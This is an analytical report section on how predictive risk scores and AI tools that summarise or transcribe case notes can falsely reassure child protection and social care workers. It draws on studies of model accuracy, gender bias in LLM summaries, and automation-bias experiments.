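### Richer data in Leicestershire and the United States

Leicestershire's early help models offer a partial test of Shafiq's argument about education data, because they used records of school absence, exclusion, special needs and free school meals. Lima Neto and colleagues tried more than a dozen kinds of model, and none had an AUC above 0.64 for identifying the young people who got the most intensive support. Ethnicity and gender made little difference to performance, although the researchers could compare only white with non-white young people because the other ethnic groups were small.

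The study also included a model to identify young people who needed no action, the nearest thing in it to a "safe" label. About 10 per cent of the young people had received no action. When the model put someone in that group, it was right 12 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that it gave the label to more than half of those tested, and that the council had given some form of help to 88 per cent of those it labelled. A worker who relied on the label would have done little better than one who picked names at random.

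The misses were also uneven. Another of the models predicted which young people would get a less intensive service, such as a group activity or a referral to another organisation. It missed 3 per cent of those aged over 12 and a half, but 38 per cent of those under seven and a half. It also missed 36 per cent of those with low school attendance four years earlier, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The two gaps may have the same cause, since most young children weren't at school four years earlier and the model had much less information about them than about teenagers.

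The researchers tried two ways to even out these errors. One reduced the overall miss rate from 21 to 15 per cent and narrowed the gaps between groups, with only a small loss of precision. The other also narrowed the gaps but raised the miss rate by more than 30 percentage points in every group. An agency that asks a supplier only whether its model treats groups equally could end up with a model like the second. Lima Neto and colleagues concluded that staff might usefully consult a model alongside the referral notes when sorting cases, but should not let it drive referrals or decide who gets a service.

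The Fragile Families Challenge, an American competition, gave researchers far more information than any council has. It used a study that followed more than 4,000 families from the birth of a child and collected almost 13,000 data points on each. About 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes, including school grades and eviction. The organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, reported in 2020 that even the best entries predicted poorly and barely beat a very basic model. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page against these systems, quotes their conclusion.

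This result weakens the claim that a model will become accurate once it has enough data. It does not refute Xantura, because none of the six outcomes was maltreatment or entry into care, and survey answers differ from the records of agencies that already have concerns about a family. Rights for Children goes further than the evidence when it describes machine learning's failure to predict risk as total. It also reports that the best model in the competition missed four in five children at risk and wrongly flagged three in five children who needed no help. Those figures appear to misdescribe the What Works results, in which about three in five *flags* were wrong. That is a much smaller number of children than three in five of all those who needed no help.

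### The Danish tool

In a rare case, outsiders obtained the formula of a Danish child protection model and worked out what it would do. Since a 2013 change in the law, Danish social workers have had to make a first assessment within 24 hours of receiving a notification (the Danish term for a referral). A research team built a model called Decision Support to help them, and tried it on 208 cases in two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained the model's weights through a freedom of information request, but not its training data, code or evaluation results.

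The developers trained the model on about 120,000 notifications made in 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months of the notification, the child went into care, the authorities received a severe notification, or the municipality began a preventive measure. These measures range from foster care to financial help or a place in a youth club, and the documents do not make clear which ones counted. The developers kept nine of nearly 300 items of information, including the child's age, the number of recent notifications, and whether the current one concerned physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse or a crime by the child.

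The formula adds up the nine weighted items, and the system converts the total into a score from 1 to 10, using cut-off points that divide the predictions into ten equal groups. A score of 1 means only that a child's total is in the lowest tenth. If every child in the country were in danger, a tenth would still get a 1. The score is not a probability of maltreatment, but Hansen and colleagues worried that social workers would read it as one.

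Age has a large effect on the score. Each extra year adds about 0.011 to the total, so four years of age add about as much as one earlier notification in the past 90 days. A 17-year-old who has never had a notification scores 8, while a newborn with a notification about her parents' substance abuse scores 6. Hansen and colleagues found no research suggesting that teenagers are at greater risk of maltreatment, and suspect that the model learned the pattern from the notifications, which are more common for older children. Younger children may be unable to tell anyone what has happened to them.

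The published weights can be used to work out Owen's score. He is four, and his one earlier referral was two years ago, too long ago for the model to count. If the person who logged the nursery's call about his bruise recorded it as a general concern, he would get a 1, but if they recorded the same call as physical abuse, he would get at least an 8. A worker who saw the 1 could not tell that it came almost entirely from his date of birth and one choice on a form.

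In the trial, a social worker rated the risk at 9 for a two-year-old who had come to the authorities' attention because of suspected neglect. The model gave a 1. Hansen and colleagues show that only the child's age could have produced this score, since any recorded item on the child's history would have raised it to at least 2. The social worker kept her score at 9. In another case, involving a 16-year-old who had committed a crime, the social worker raised her score from 4 to 8 after seeing that the model gave a 10. Social workers changed their scores in 21 per cent of cases after seeing the model's. Nobody has published what later happened to these children, so it is impossible to say how often the changes were for the better.

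The audit also found faults in how the developers tested the model. An earlier version had an AUC of about 0.75, but the developers had put all the variables on a common scale before separating the training and test cases, which let some information about the test cases into the training. Hansen and colleagues treat this as a serious fault and cite research in which comparable mistakes made a large difference. But with 120,000 notifications, leaving out the test cases would hardly change the averages used for scaling, so this leak probably mattered little.

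Two other faults are harder to dismiss. The first is that severe notifications are among both the model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts, so the model partly predicts that a child with one severe notification will have another. The second would appear once the tool was in use. Social workers decide whether a child goes into care or gets a preventive measure, and the model counts both as maltreatment. If a social worker intervenes because the score is high, or does nothing because it is low, her decision makes the score look correct. An agency that evaluated the tool on its own later records could therefore conclude that it was working well while children came to harm unnoticed.

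The developers declined to share their evaluation, and have since built a new version with a different kind of model and a higher reported AUC. By the time of the audit, they had paused a further trial because independent lawyers doubted that it was legal to test the tool on real cases. The audit could not measure what share of maltreated children the tool would miss, because that would require the data. It shows that a tool can reach social workers with faults that anyone could find by entering details of a few invented children into the formula.

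### Unpublished error rates

Few developers publish enough for anyone to judge what a low score means. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (*Beware the algorithm*, 2026) searched 5,393 records for empirical research on predictive analytics in children's services and found 37 studies. Most of the models came with limited information on how they were built or how often they were wrong. The studies rarely examined bias or the harm that wrong flags do to families, yet many predicted that linked data would help the tools spread quickly. Without a sensitivity figure and the share of children flagged, a social worker can't calculate how much a missing flag should reassure her.

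In 2025, Bull, Kisely and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of machine learning in child protection. According to their abstract, in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), all 11 had a high or unclear risk of bias on a standard checklist for prediction studies. Bias here means that a study's design could make a model look better than it is. Only four of the studies gave enough detail that others could probably reproduce the model.

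The same bibliography includes a test with more favourable results. Chor, Luo and colleagues (2025) used records on 12,621 young people in the care of a large Midwestern state to predict who would need a programme that helps prevent foster placements from breaking down. They tested the models on later periods than those used for training, which is a more demanding design. They also measured how well a model could pick the 100 young people with the greatest need if the programme had room for 100. The best model's precision was ten times the baseline.

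That is a good reason to consider using a model to allocate places on a programme. But it is no reassurance about the young people ranked 101st and below, some of whom may need the programme just as badly. A ranking can be very good at the top and of little use for the rest of the list, so an agency has to know which part it means to rely on.

Prediction still has strong support in parts of American policy. FREOPP, a think tank sympathetic to the models, argues that earlier referrals, police calls and emergency visits may each look minor but together form a worrying picture. It notes that the federal Administration for Children and Families published an issue brief in 2026 on the opportunities for predictive risk modelling. The argument is persuasive in a case like Owen's, where the warning signs are in different systems. But it is an argument for gathering the information, and does not by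 itself show that a model's low score is reliable.

Checking scores against hospital or death records would also avoid the circularity in the Danish tool, because a high score cannot cause an injury just by prompting a removal. *Better Together* (2025), a randomised trial in Colorado discussed in a later section, uses outside data on child health.

### Low-risk labels and suicide

Mental health services have sorted patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide for decades, mostly by clinical judgement or questionnaire rather than software. In 2016 Matthew Large and colleagues pooled studies that had followed psychiatric patients after such a rating. Patients in the high-risk groups were more likely to die by suicide, but about half of the suicides were among patients in the lower-risk groups, which were much larger. The great majority of high-risk patients did not die by suicide.

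The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence sets clinical guidance for the health service in England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, it advised clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should have treatment or who can go home. It also advised against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. It recommended that clinicians instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe, including when the person would previously have been rated low risk.

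## Tests of tools that read and summarise case notes

A summary from a record-reading tool can falsely reassure a worker, just as a low score can. It may leave out or understate an important detail, miss a pattern that built up over years, or include something that never happened. These fictional extracts show one example of each.

| | In the notes | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Mrs Begum up and dressed, ate some toast, took her tablets. Says her son has her bank card now and she can't get money for shopping." | "Mrs Begum was dressed, eating and taking her medication." |
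| Softened wording | "Dad held mum against the door by her throat. Leah, 6, was on the stairs." | "Leah has witnessed some conflict between her parents." |
| Missed pattern | "May 2023: house tidy, Jay asleep upstairs. February 2024: house tidy, Jay at his nan's. January 2025: house tidy, Jay in the bath." | "Workers have visited three times since 2023 and found good home conditions each time." |
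| Invented fact | "Health visitor to weigh Mia next week." | "The health visitor has weighed Mia and has no concerns." |

Everything in Mrs Begum's summary is true, but it omits the bank card, a possible sign of financial abuse. A worker who checked each statement against the notes would find no mistake. To discover the omission she would have to read the notes in full, and then the tool would have saved her no time. A model that must reduce 400 words to 50 has to leave things out, and it may treat the toast and the bank card as equally important unless someone has specified what matters in safeguarding.

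Leah's summary isn't exactly false either, but "some conflict" could describe an argument about money. A manager who read only that phrase would not know that one parent had held the other by the throat.

No single note about Jay is alarming, but it is worrying that none of these visitors saw him in 20 months and that nobody pointed this out in the notes. A search for signs of injury would probably not find these notes. If the tool summarised each visit separately and then combined the results, it might drop the mentions of the bath and the nan at the first step and keep only the tidy house.

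Mia's summary reports a planned check as completed. Language models produce text that is likely given what came before, and in case files a planned visit is often followed by a note that it took place. The worker can find the error by looking for the health visitor's entry, but only if she already suspects that the summary is wrong.

Some agencies encourage workers to use a summary to decide whether to read further. Ohio's case system has a button that summarises an item in a child's file. In *Traverse Case Discovery Features*, a memo to the state's child protection agencies, Carter (2025) explained that caseworkers could use the summary to tell whether they had the right item or needed to do more research. This is a sensible way to get through a long file, but if the summary leaves out the worrying part, the worker may never open the original.

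### Summaries of older people's care records

The most detailed test on English records comes from the London School of Economics. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London council wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a second version of each description with the person's gender swapped, so that a Mrs Smith who could not get around her flat became a Mr Smith with the same difficulty. He discarded pairs that differed in any other way, leaving 617.

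Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019, and the other two, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Both versions of each description contained the same facts, so a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

Rickman found no significant gender differences in Llama 3's summaries. Gemma's differed the most, as these counts show.

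| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries of men contained 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms than summaries of women, which is a fairly small gap. The wording differed more. Gemma's summaries of women often began by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), while its summaries of men began with the man and his needs. The summaries described men as "unable" to do things and women as managing "despite" their difficulties.

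Some of the pairs differed in ways that would concern anyone who allocates care. In one, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred only to "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. The woman, whose notes were identical, was described as independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations". A manager who read only the woman's summary would have little reason to treat her case as urgent.

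The summaries could also disadvantage men. For one pair of notes, the older T5 model described the woman as dishevelled, with dirty clothes. The man's summary included "He is fine" and did not mention his clothes, a detail that might have prompted a worker to ask about self-neglect.

Rickman also checked whether the models were adding illnesses to one gender's summaries or dropping them from the other's. He searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had named a condition that was not in the original. Gemma's gender gap therefore came mainly from leaving conditions out. The search covered only diagnoses, so it would not have caught an invented appointment like Mia's, or a false statement that someone had never had a fall.

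The models produce slightly different text each time, so the difference within any single pair of summaries could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because Rickman found it again in about 400 artificial case notes. His evidence on tone is weaker than his evidence on words, because his two automatic measures of how positive a summary sounded were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09.

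The study's main limitation for assessing false reassurance is that it compares summaries about women with summaries about men, but does not measure how much of the original notes either keeps. A model that left the same bruise out of both summaries would pass this comparison. Llama 3's summaries about women contained 13,696 physical health terms, fewer than Gemma's 14,391, although differences in summary length might explain this. A council that chose Llama 3 based on these results would have some assurance that the model treats men and women alike, but no assurance that its summaries include the important information.

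The results also don't cover cases like Leah's or Jay's. Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation, and descriptions longer than 500 words, because his computer ran out of memory. The two newer models were also small, and agencies can now buy much more capable systems. Those may omit less, but someone would have to test them on care records to find out.

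No social worker used the summaries to make a decision. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some of the false impressions, but thinks it optimistic to assume it would correct all of them. Some people will not get a meeting soon, because managers use written records to decide how urgently to act.

### Finding abuse and drug use in notes

A worker can also ask a model whether the notes mention a specific risk, such as domestic violence or a parent's drug use, rather than to summarise the whole file. This avoids part of the omission problem, because the worker has told the model what to look for.

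*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) cites earlier studies as establishing that language models can reliably detect whether a child welfare narrative contains a given problem. These include small models that an agency can run on its own computers, which matters for confidential files. The paper then takes on a harder task, identifying which type of substance a narrative refers to, using the categories in the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5. This is difficult because the same word can mean different things in context. "Tested positive for cocaine", "tested negative for cocaine" and "says her brother sells cocaine" all name the drug, but only the first is good evidence that the parent uses it.

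An agency told that a detector works "reliably" still needs its sensitivity and precision for each problem separately, because a detector that finds nearly every mention of alcohol but misses a third of the mentions of opioids may still have a high overall score. How many misses are acceptable also depends on what the agency uses the detector for. An estimate of how many families in a state have a drug problem can tolerate a few misses, especially if some wrong detections offset them, but when the agency is checking individual files, a wrong detection in one family's file doesn't help a child whose file the detector missed.

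These figures also measure how well the detector finds what is in the notes, which is different from the sensitivity of a predictive risk model. Suppose that 100 children on a team's caseload live with domestic violence, that the notes mention it for 60 of them, and that the detector finds 57 of those 60. Its sensitivity when tested against the notes is 95 per cent. But it has identified only 57 per cent of the children who live with violence, and a better detector could raise that to no more than 60 per cent.

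*The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper on how algorithms allocate scarce help, describes a language model that reads case notes for signs of progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. The plan sets out what the parents must do to resolve the agency's safety concerns before the agency closes the case. The researchers gave the model a case note and one goal from the plan, following a method that Moon and colleagues published in 2026 for tracking such goals. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs, to 0.1. A low temperature makes the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

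The test did not measure whether the tool could find abuse, but it is relevant because a label such as "progress made" could reassure a worker just as the agency is deciding whether to end its involvement. For example, a father who has attended every session of a parenting course has made documented progress towards that goal, but he may still be hitting his son.

### What social workers report about transcription tools

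Transcription tools are among the most common AI tools in councils. They turn audio from a visit or meeting into a draft note. Their errors matter here because the draft becomes part of the record, and any tool that later searches or summarises the file will treat it as accurate.

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, which reports interviews about these tools with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, says the authorities were in England and Scotland and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025. It counts managers among the 39, while Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes all 39 as social workers who had used the tools. The institute's page for the wider project, *Transcribing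 trust*, mentions Keir Starmer's claim as prime minister that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork, and calls for evidence on what the tools do in practice.

The social workers were largely enthusiastic. They reported less time on administration, better relationships with the people they supported and a better work-life balance, according to a Community Care article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). The same article reports that the institute warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. CARE (2026), a campaign group, says the research found a risk of false details and "gibberish" in the records. It also reports that some official records had contained mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts.

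A false warning of suicidal thoughts is the opposite of false reassurance, since it would probably lead to more attention. But a tool that can add a danger nobody mentioned could also add false reassurance, which a busy worker might be less likely to question.

Safeguards against such errors were inconsistent, and the social workers disagreed about when it was appropriate to use the tools. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that views also varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for overseeing them. Employers nevertheless held social workers fully accountable for their use of the tools, often without giving them enough training or guidance. Councils' own evaluations focused more on efficiency than on the effects on people who receive care.

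That makes the reported time savings hard to interpret. If a tool saves 30 minutes of typing and a careful check of the draft takes 20, the worker saves ten minutes. A colleague who barely glances at the draft saves nearly 30, so an evaluation that counts only minutes would make her look like the more successful user. The institute's *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that outputs nobody reviews properly could have serious consequences. It calls for regulation, testing and guidance.

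Interviews are good evidence that these errors happen and that workers disagree about who should catch them, which a test on old records could not have shown. But 39 interviews can't establish how often the errors occur, and they probably reveal some kinds better than others. A social worker who was at the meeting may well notice if the draft includes a suicidal thought that nobody expressed, but she is less likely to notice if it omits a remark about a bank card, particularly if she reads it two days later, after six other visits. A colleague who takes over the case next year and wasn't at the meeting may miss both errors.

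This may be why the interviews and Rickman's test seem to point to different problems. The accounts of the interviews emphasise invented content, while Rickman found that omission explained most of the gender gap. Transcription tools can also mishear speech, whereas Rickman's models worked from clean text. Neither study measured how often a tool leaves out something relevant to a person's safety. Researchers could ask experienced practitioners to read complete files and list the facts a colleague must know. They could then count how many of those facts appear in the summary in equally plain words.

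### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a national safeguarding body, already uses summaries on live cases. It decides who must not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people who may have harmed someone, and the DBS can add those people to its Barred Lists. The DBS (2026) reported that almost 110,000 people are on the lists and that referrals grew by 9 per cent in the year to March 2026. In the same year, it ran AI trials in its barring work and developed a tool to summarise referrals.

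In October 2026 the DBS published an entry for the tool in the government's register of algorithms. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the entry at length. When a caseworker first opens a referral that arrived through the online portal, the tool attaches a summary of the evidence. One model searches for relevant passages, another writes captions for images, and a third writes the summary. Each point has a citation to its source document.

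Caseworkers see the summaries at triage, the first look at a case. According to the official entry, they "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". The entry lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk. The safeguards it describes are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material.

Illingworth reports that the DBS has published no figure for the tool's accuracy. The annual accounts give a quality rate of 99.94 per cent for closed barring cases, but that rate applies to the closures, not the summaries, and it covers a year when the tool was still in development. According to the official entry, staff tested the tool first on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases.

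A tool that made no serious omissions in a test of 140 cases could still make about 25 a month in use. When a test of *n* cases finds no failures, a rough upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is 3/*n*. For 140 cases that is about 2 per cent, and the triage team receives around 1,200 cases a month. The test would also reveal omissions only if somebody had read every page of the 140 files to look for them.

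The tool's automated checks also test whether the summary follows from the passages the search retrieved and adds nothing unsupported. Illingworth's main objection is that these checks cannot detect a bad search. If the search misses the page on which a former colleague describes an assault, the summary can still be faithful to the other pages, pass both checks and have working citations. The caseworker then sees a well-sourced document with nothing alarming in it, and the case may stop at triage.

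He is right about the checks. He is less convincing when he suggests that the DBS has decided these files are not worth a human being's time, since its own rules require caseworkers to read the evidence. They may also have time to do so. About 16 people share the 1,200 cases, so each handles three or four per working day, with roughly two hours for each case if they do little else. If its system logs which documents people open, the DBS could find out whether they spend that time reading the file or only the summary. It could count how often a caseworker closes a referral without opening the documents that the summary does not cite.

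## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

A controlled experiment can test whether an AI summary makes caseworkers skip the file. A log of which documents they open can show that they skip it, but they may simply have been too busy to read it. In an experiment, the researcher gives every participant the same case, randomly assigns the cue each one sees, and compares their decisions. For example, 300 screening workers could read Owen's referral, a third with no software, a third with a green band and a third with a red one. If clearly more workers screened him out with the green band than with no software, the band would be the likely reason, because only chance decided who saw it.

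Researchers can also show a wrong cue on purpose, which would be unethical in a real child's case. They know the right answer to each case, so they avoid the missing outcomes that distort tests on old records.

### Missed events in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response.

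The researchers programmed the aid to fail 12 times. For six events it displayed nothing, and for another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
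| Events missed, of the six with no message | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | – | 3.92 (65%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

During the six events with no message, both groups had the same information on their screens. The only difference was that the group that missed far more events had an aid that usually alerted them. This is very close to false reassurance from a missing flag. When the aid was wrong, the students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although another part of the same screen showed the mistake.

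Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, and an agency that looked only at total scores would probably buy it. Whether it should depends on the share of events the aid announces. The aid improved performance by about 13 percentage points on the events where it was right and reduced it by about 38 points on the events it missed. By the inequality given earlier, and leaving aside the wrong recommendations, such an aid improves overall performance only if it announces at least three-quarters of events. This one announced 94 per cent, but the English risk models identified only about one in five of the children they were meant to find. The comparison is rough, because students with a worse aid might have checked the gauges more, and because Skitka counted any response to an event when the aid gave no message but only correct responses when it gave one.

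Professional pilots followed false messages too. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display wrongly announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Almost all of them still shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A rule that workers must check the source documents may fail in the same way, since people can sincerely agree with a rule and still not follow it when an alert appears.

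In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested how missing prompts affect professionals in breast screening. They asked 20 readers of mammograms to examine 60 sets of films with software that marked suspicious areas. They had chosen an unusually large number of cancers for which the software's output was wrong. Another 19 readers examined the same films without the software. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The two groups took part in separate studies, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But the missing marks seem to have made trained readers worse at a familiar task.

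### Why people follow the cue

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations for these errors: people choose the option that takes the least effort, they try less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they treat the computer as an authority. Time pressure is another common explanation.

The best-supported explanation for automation bias is that relying on the computer saves effort. Skitka tested whether people fail to look at other information, or look at it and discount it in favour of the computer. She gave 200 students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station in which the computer contradicted the gauges. Each scenario gave both readings and the reliability of each source, so the students did not have to look for anything. Scores ranged from −1 for always choosing the gauges to +1 for always choosing the computer. The averages in the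 three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer.

In the version most relevant to low-risk labels, the gauges showed that a reactor was overheating while the computer reported that all systems were fine. Students followed the gauges in about 69 per cent of their choices (an average score of −0.38). They also tended to shut the reactor down when only the computer recommended it, so their choices partly reflect a preference for acting when something might be wrong. A screening worker may feel less free to act, because an investigation is hard on the family and takes up a colleague's week.

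If the same is true in social care, a green band is more likely to make a worker miss evidence she hasn't yet seen than discount evidence she already has. Owen's worker has already heard about the bruise and may well give it due weight, but the letter about the burn is in an attachment, and the green band gives her a reason not to open it.

The evidence that people treat the computer as an authority is mixed. In the simulator, students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But they estimated that it announced only 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they still missed many of the events it did not announce. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded from a second experiment, published in 2000, that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, and that commission errors came partly from not taking in other information and partly from a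 belief that the aid had better judgement.

Shared responsibility also has some support. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But only 39 students answered, all after the task. Some may have relied on the aid because they felt less responsible, while others may have said so to explain their mistakes.

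The simulator kept everyone busy, so it cannot show what time pressure adds. A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues came closer to testing this. People overlooked failures of an automated monitor when they had other tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. This is evidence about divided attention more than deadlines, although a duty worker with a ringing phone and 15 open referrals has both problems.

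Seeing the software fail can make people more careful. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2012) found that seeing an aid fail affected people more than seeing it work well. Social workers may rarely see such failures, because a child whom the tool missed and nobody investigated may never come to their attention again.

### Accountability, training and a second person

In the 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors when they know they will have to account for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. An agency that checks whether a worker screened a referral within 24 hours, but never whether her decision was right, may therefore gain little from putting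 her name on it.

The result was less encouraging with professionals: in an experiment with airline pilots that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998, imposed accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have improved their checking, or careful pilots may just tend to feel accountable. The finding gives some support for having a named professional, but it does not show that an agency can make staff feel accountable by adding a signature box.

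Skitka tested other remedies on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some received only the usual instructions, some learned that they had to verify every recommendation, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside each recommendation.

Only the lesson about errors clearly reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for those given the usual instructions. Nothing reduced omission errors, which are the kind a missing flag leads to. This is discouraging for rules that rely on awareness, as the European Union's AI Act partly does.

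Adding a second person did not help either, although the co-pilot also had to solve many multiplication problems while watching the screen. A manager who countersigns decisions between other tasks is in a similar position, but one who has time to read the file first may do better.

### Public decisions and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied these questions in public administration rather than aviation, in three experiments in the Netherlands published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust software more than other advice, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

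The researchers found no such difference in their first experiment, with 605 people, or in their second, with 904. These findings are compatible with the simulator results because the simulator students had to look for the contradictory evidence, whereas the Dutch participants had it in front of them, as did the students in Skitka's written scenarios. Both groups in the Dutch experiments received advice, so comparing them could not show how much people rely on advice in general.

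The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype *selective adherence*. A worker who does this with risk flags may believe she is using her own judgement, because she does not follow every flag. But if she accepts the high scores of poor families and questions those of affluent ones, her overrides will make decisions less fair.

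The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special trust in the algorithm, but it did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

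Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested something closer to risk scoring in child protection in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked 554 people, recruited online, to predict how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but were less accurate than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the score and their own predictions were. Seeing the scores led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

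The lower predictions raise concern about false reassurance. If social workers behaved the same way, a low score could reassure them most about families they already found respectable. Selective adherence would then lead to more missed children as well as more unfair investigations. Neither experiment tested this, and Green and Chen's participants were not professionals.

### Comparisons with the better of the two alone

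*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as screening workers do, people with AI also did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27).

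Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI correctly classified 73 per cent of hotel reviews as real or fake, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with the AI. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

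It is unclear which of these cases child protection resembles. The earlier study in which ChatGPT and social workers judged the same 12 referrals found no significant difference between them. If a person has to make the decision anyway, it is more relevant to compare people using AI with people working alone. That comparison favours using AI on average, but an average can hide the errors that matter most. In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid had a higher total score than those without it, but missed over 13 times as many of the events the aid did not announce.

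Suppliers often add explanations or confidence levels to help users decide when to trust a score. In the 2024 analysis, neither made a significant difference. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people gained more from the AI when it explained its output. They warn that this result is exploratory and does not show cause and effect.

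The newer analysis found a similar overall pattern to the earlier one. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to tools that read records than to risk scores. AI agents did its searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

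### The missing experiment with social care staff

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and none could harm a child by being wrong. It is hard to know which way this affects the results. A social worker may take more care over a real referral than a student takes over a simulated gauge. But she may also trust her tool more, having used it for two years without noticing a serious mistake, while the students used theirs for about an hour. Trained professionals are also affected. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the least experienced were more likely to follow them.

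Researchers can't deliberately give workers wrong scores in live cases, but a fault can produce them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) analyses the decisions of call workers in Allegheny County who were given wrong scores in this way.

Controlled experiments with social workers, benefit officers or safeguarding staff appear rare. The Dutch civil servants made decisions about teachers, not people at risk. The Danish trial described earlier shows how often social workers changed their ratings after seeing the score, but not whether they would have looked at the case differently without the tool. None of the experiments in this section compared how child protection workers handled the same referral with a low score, with no flag and with no software.

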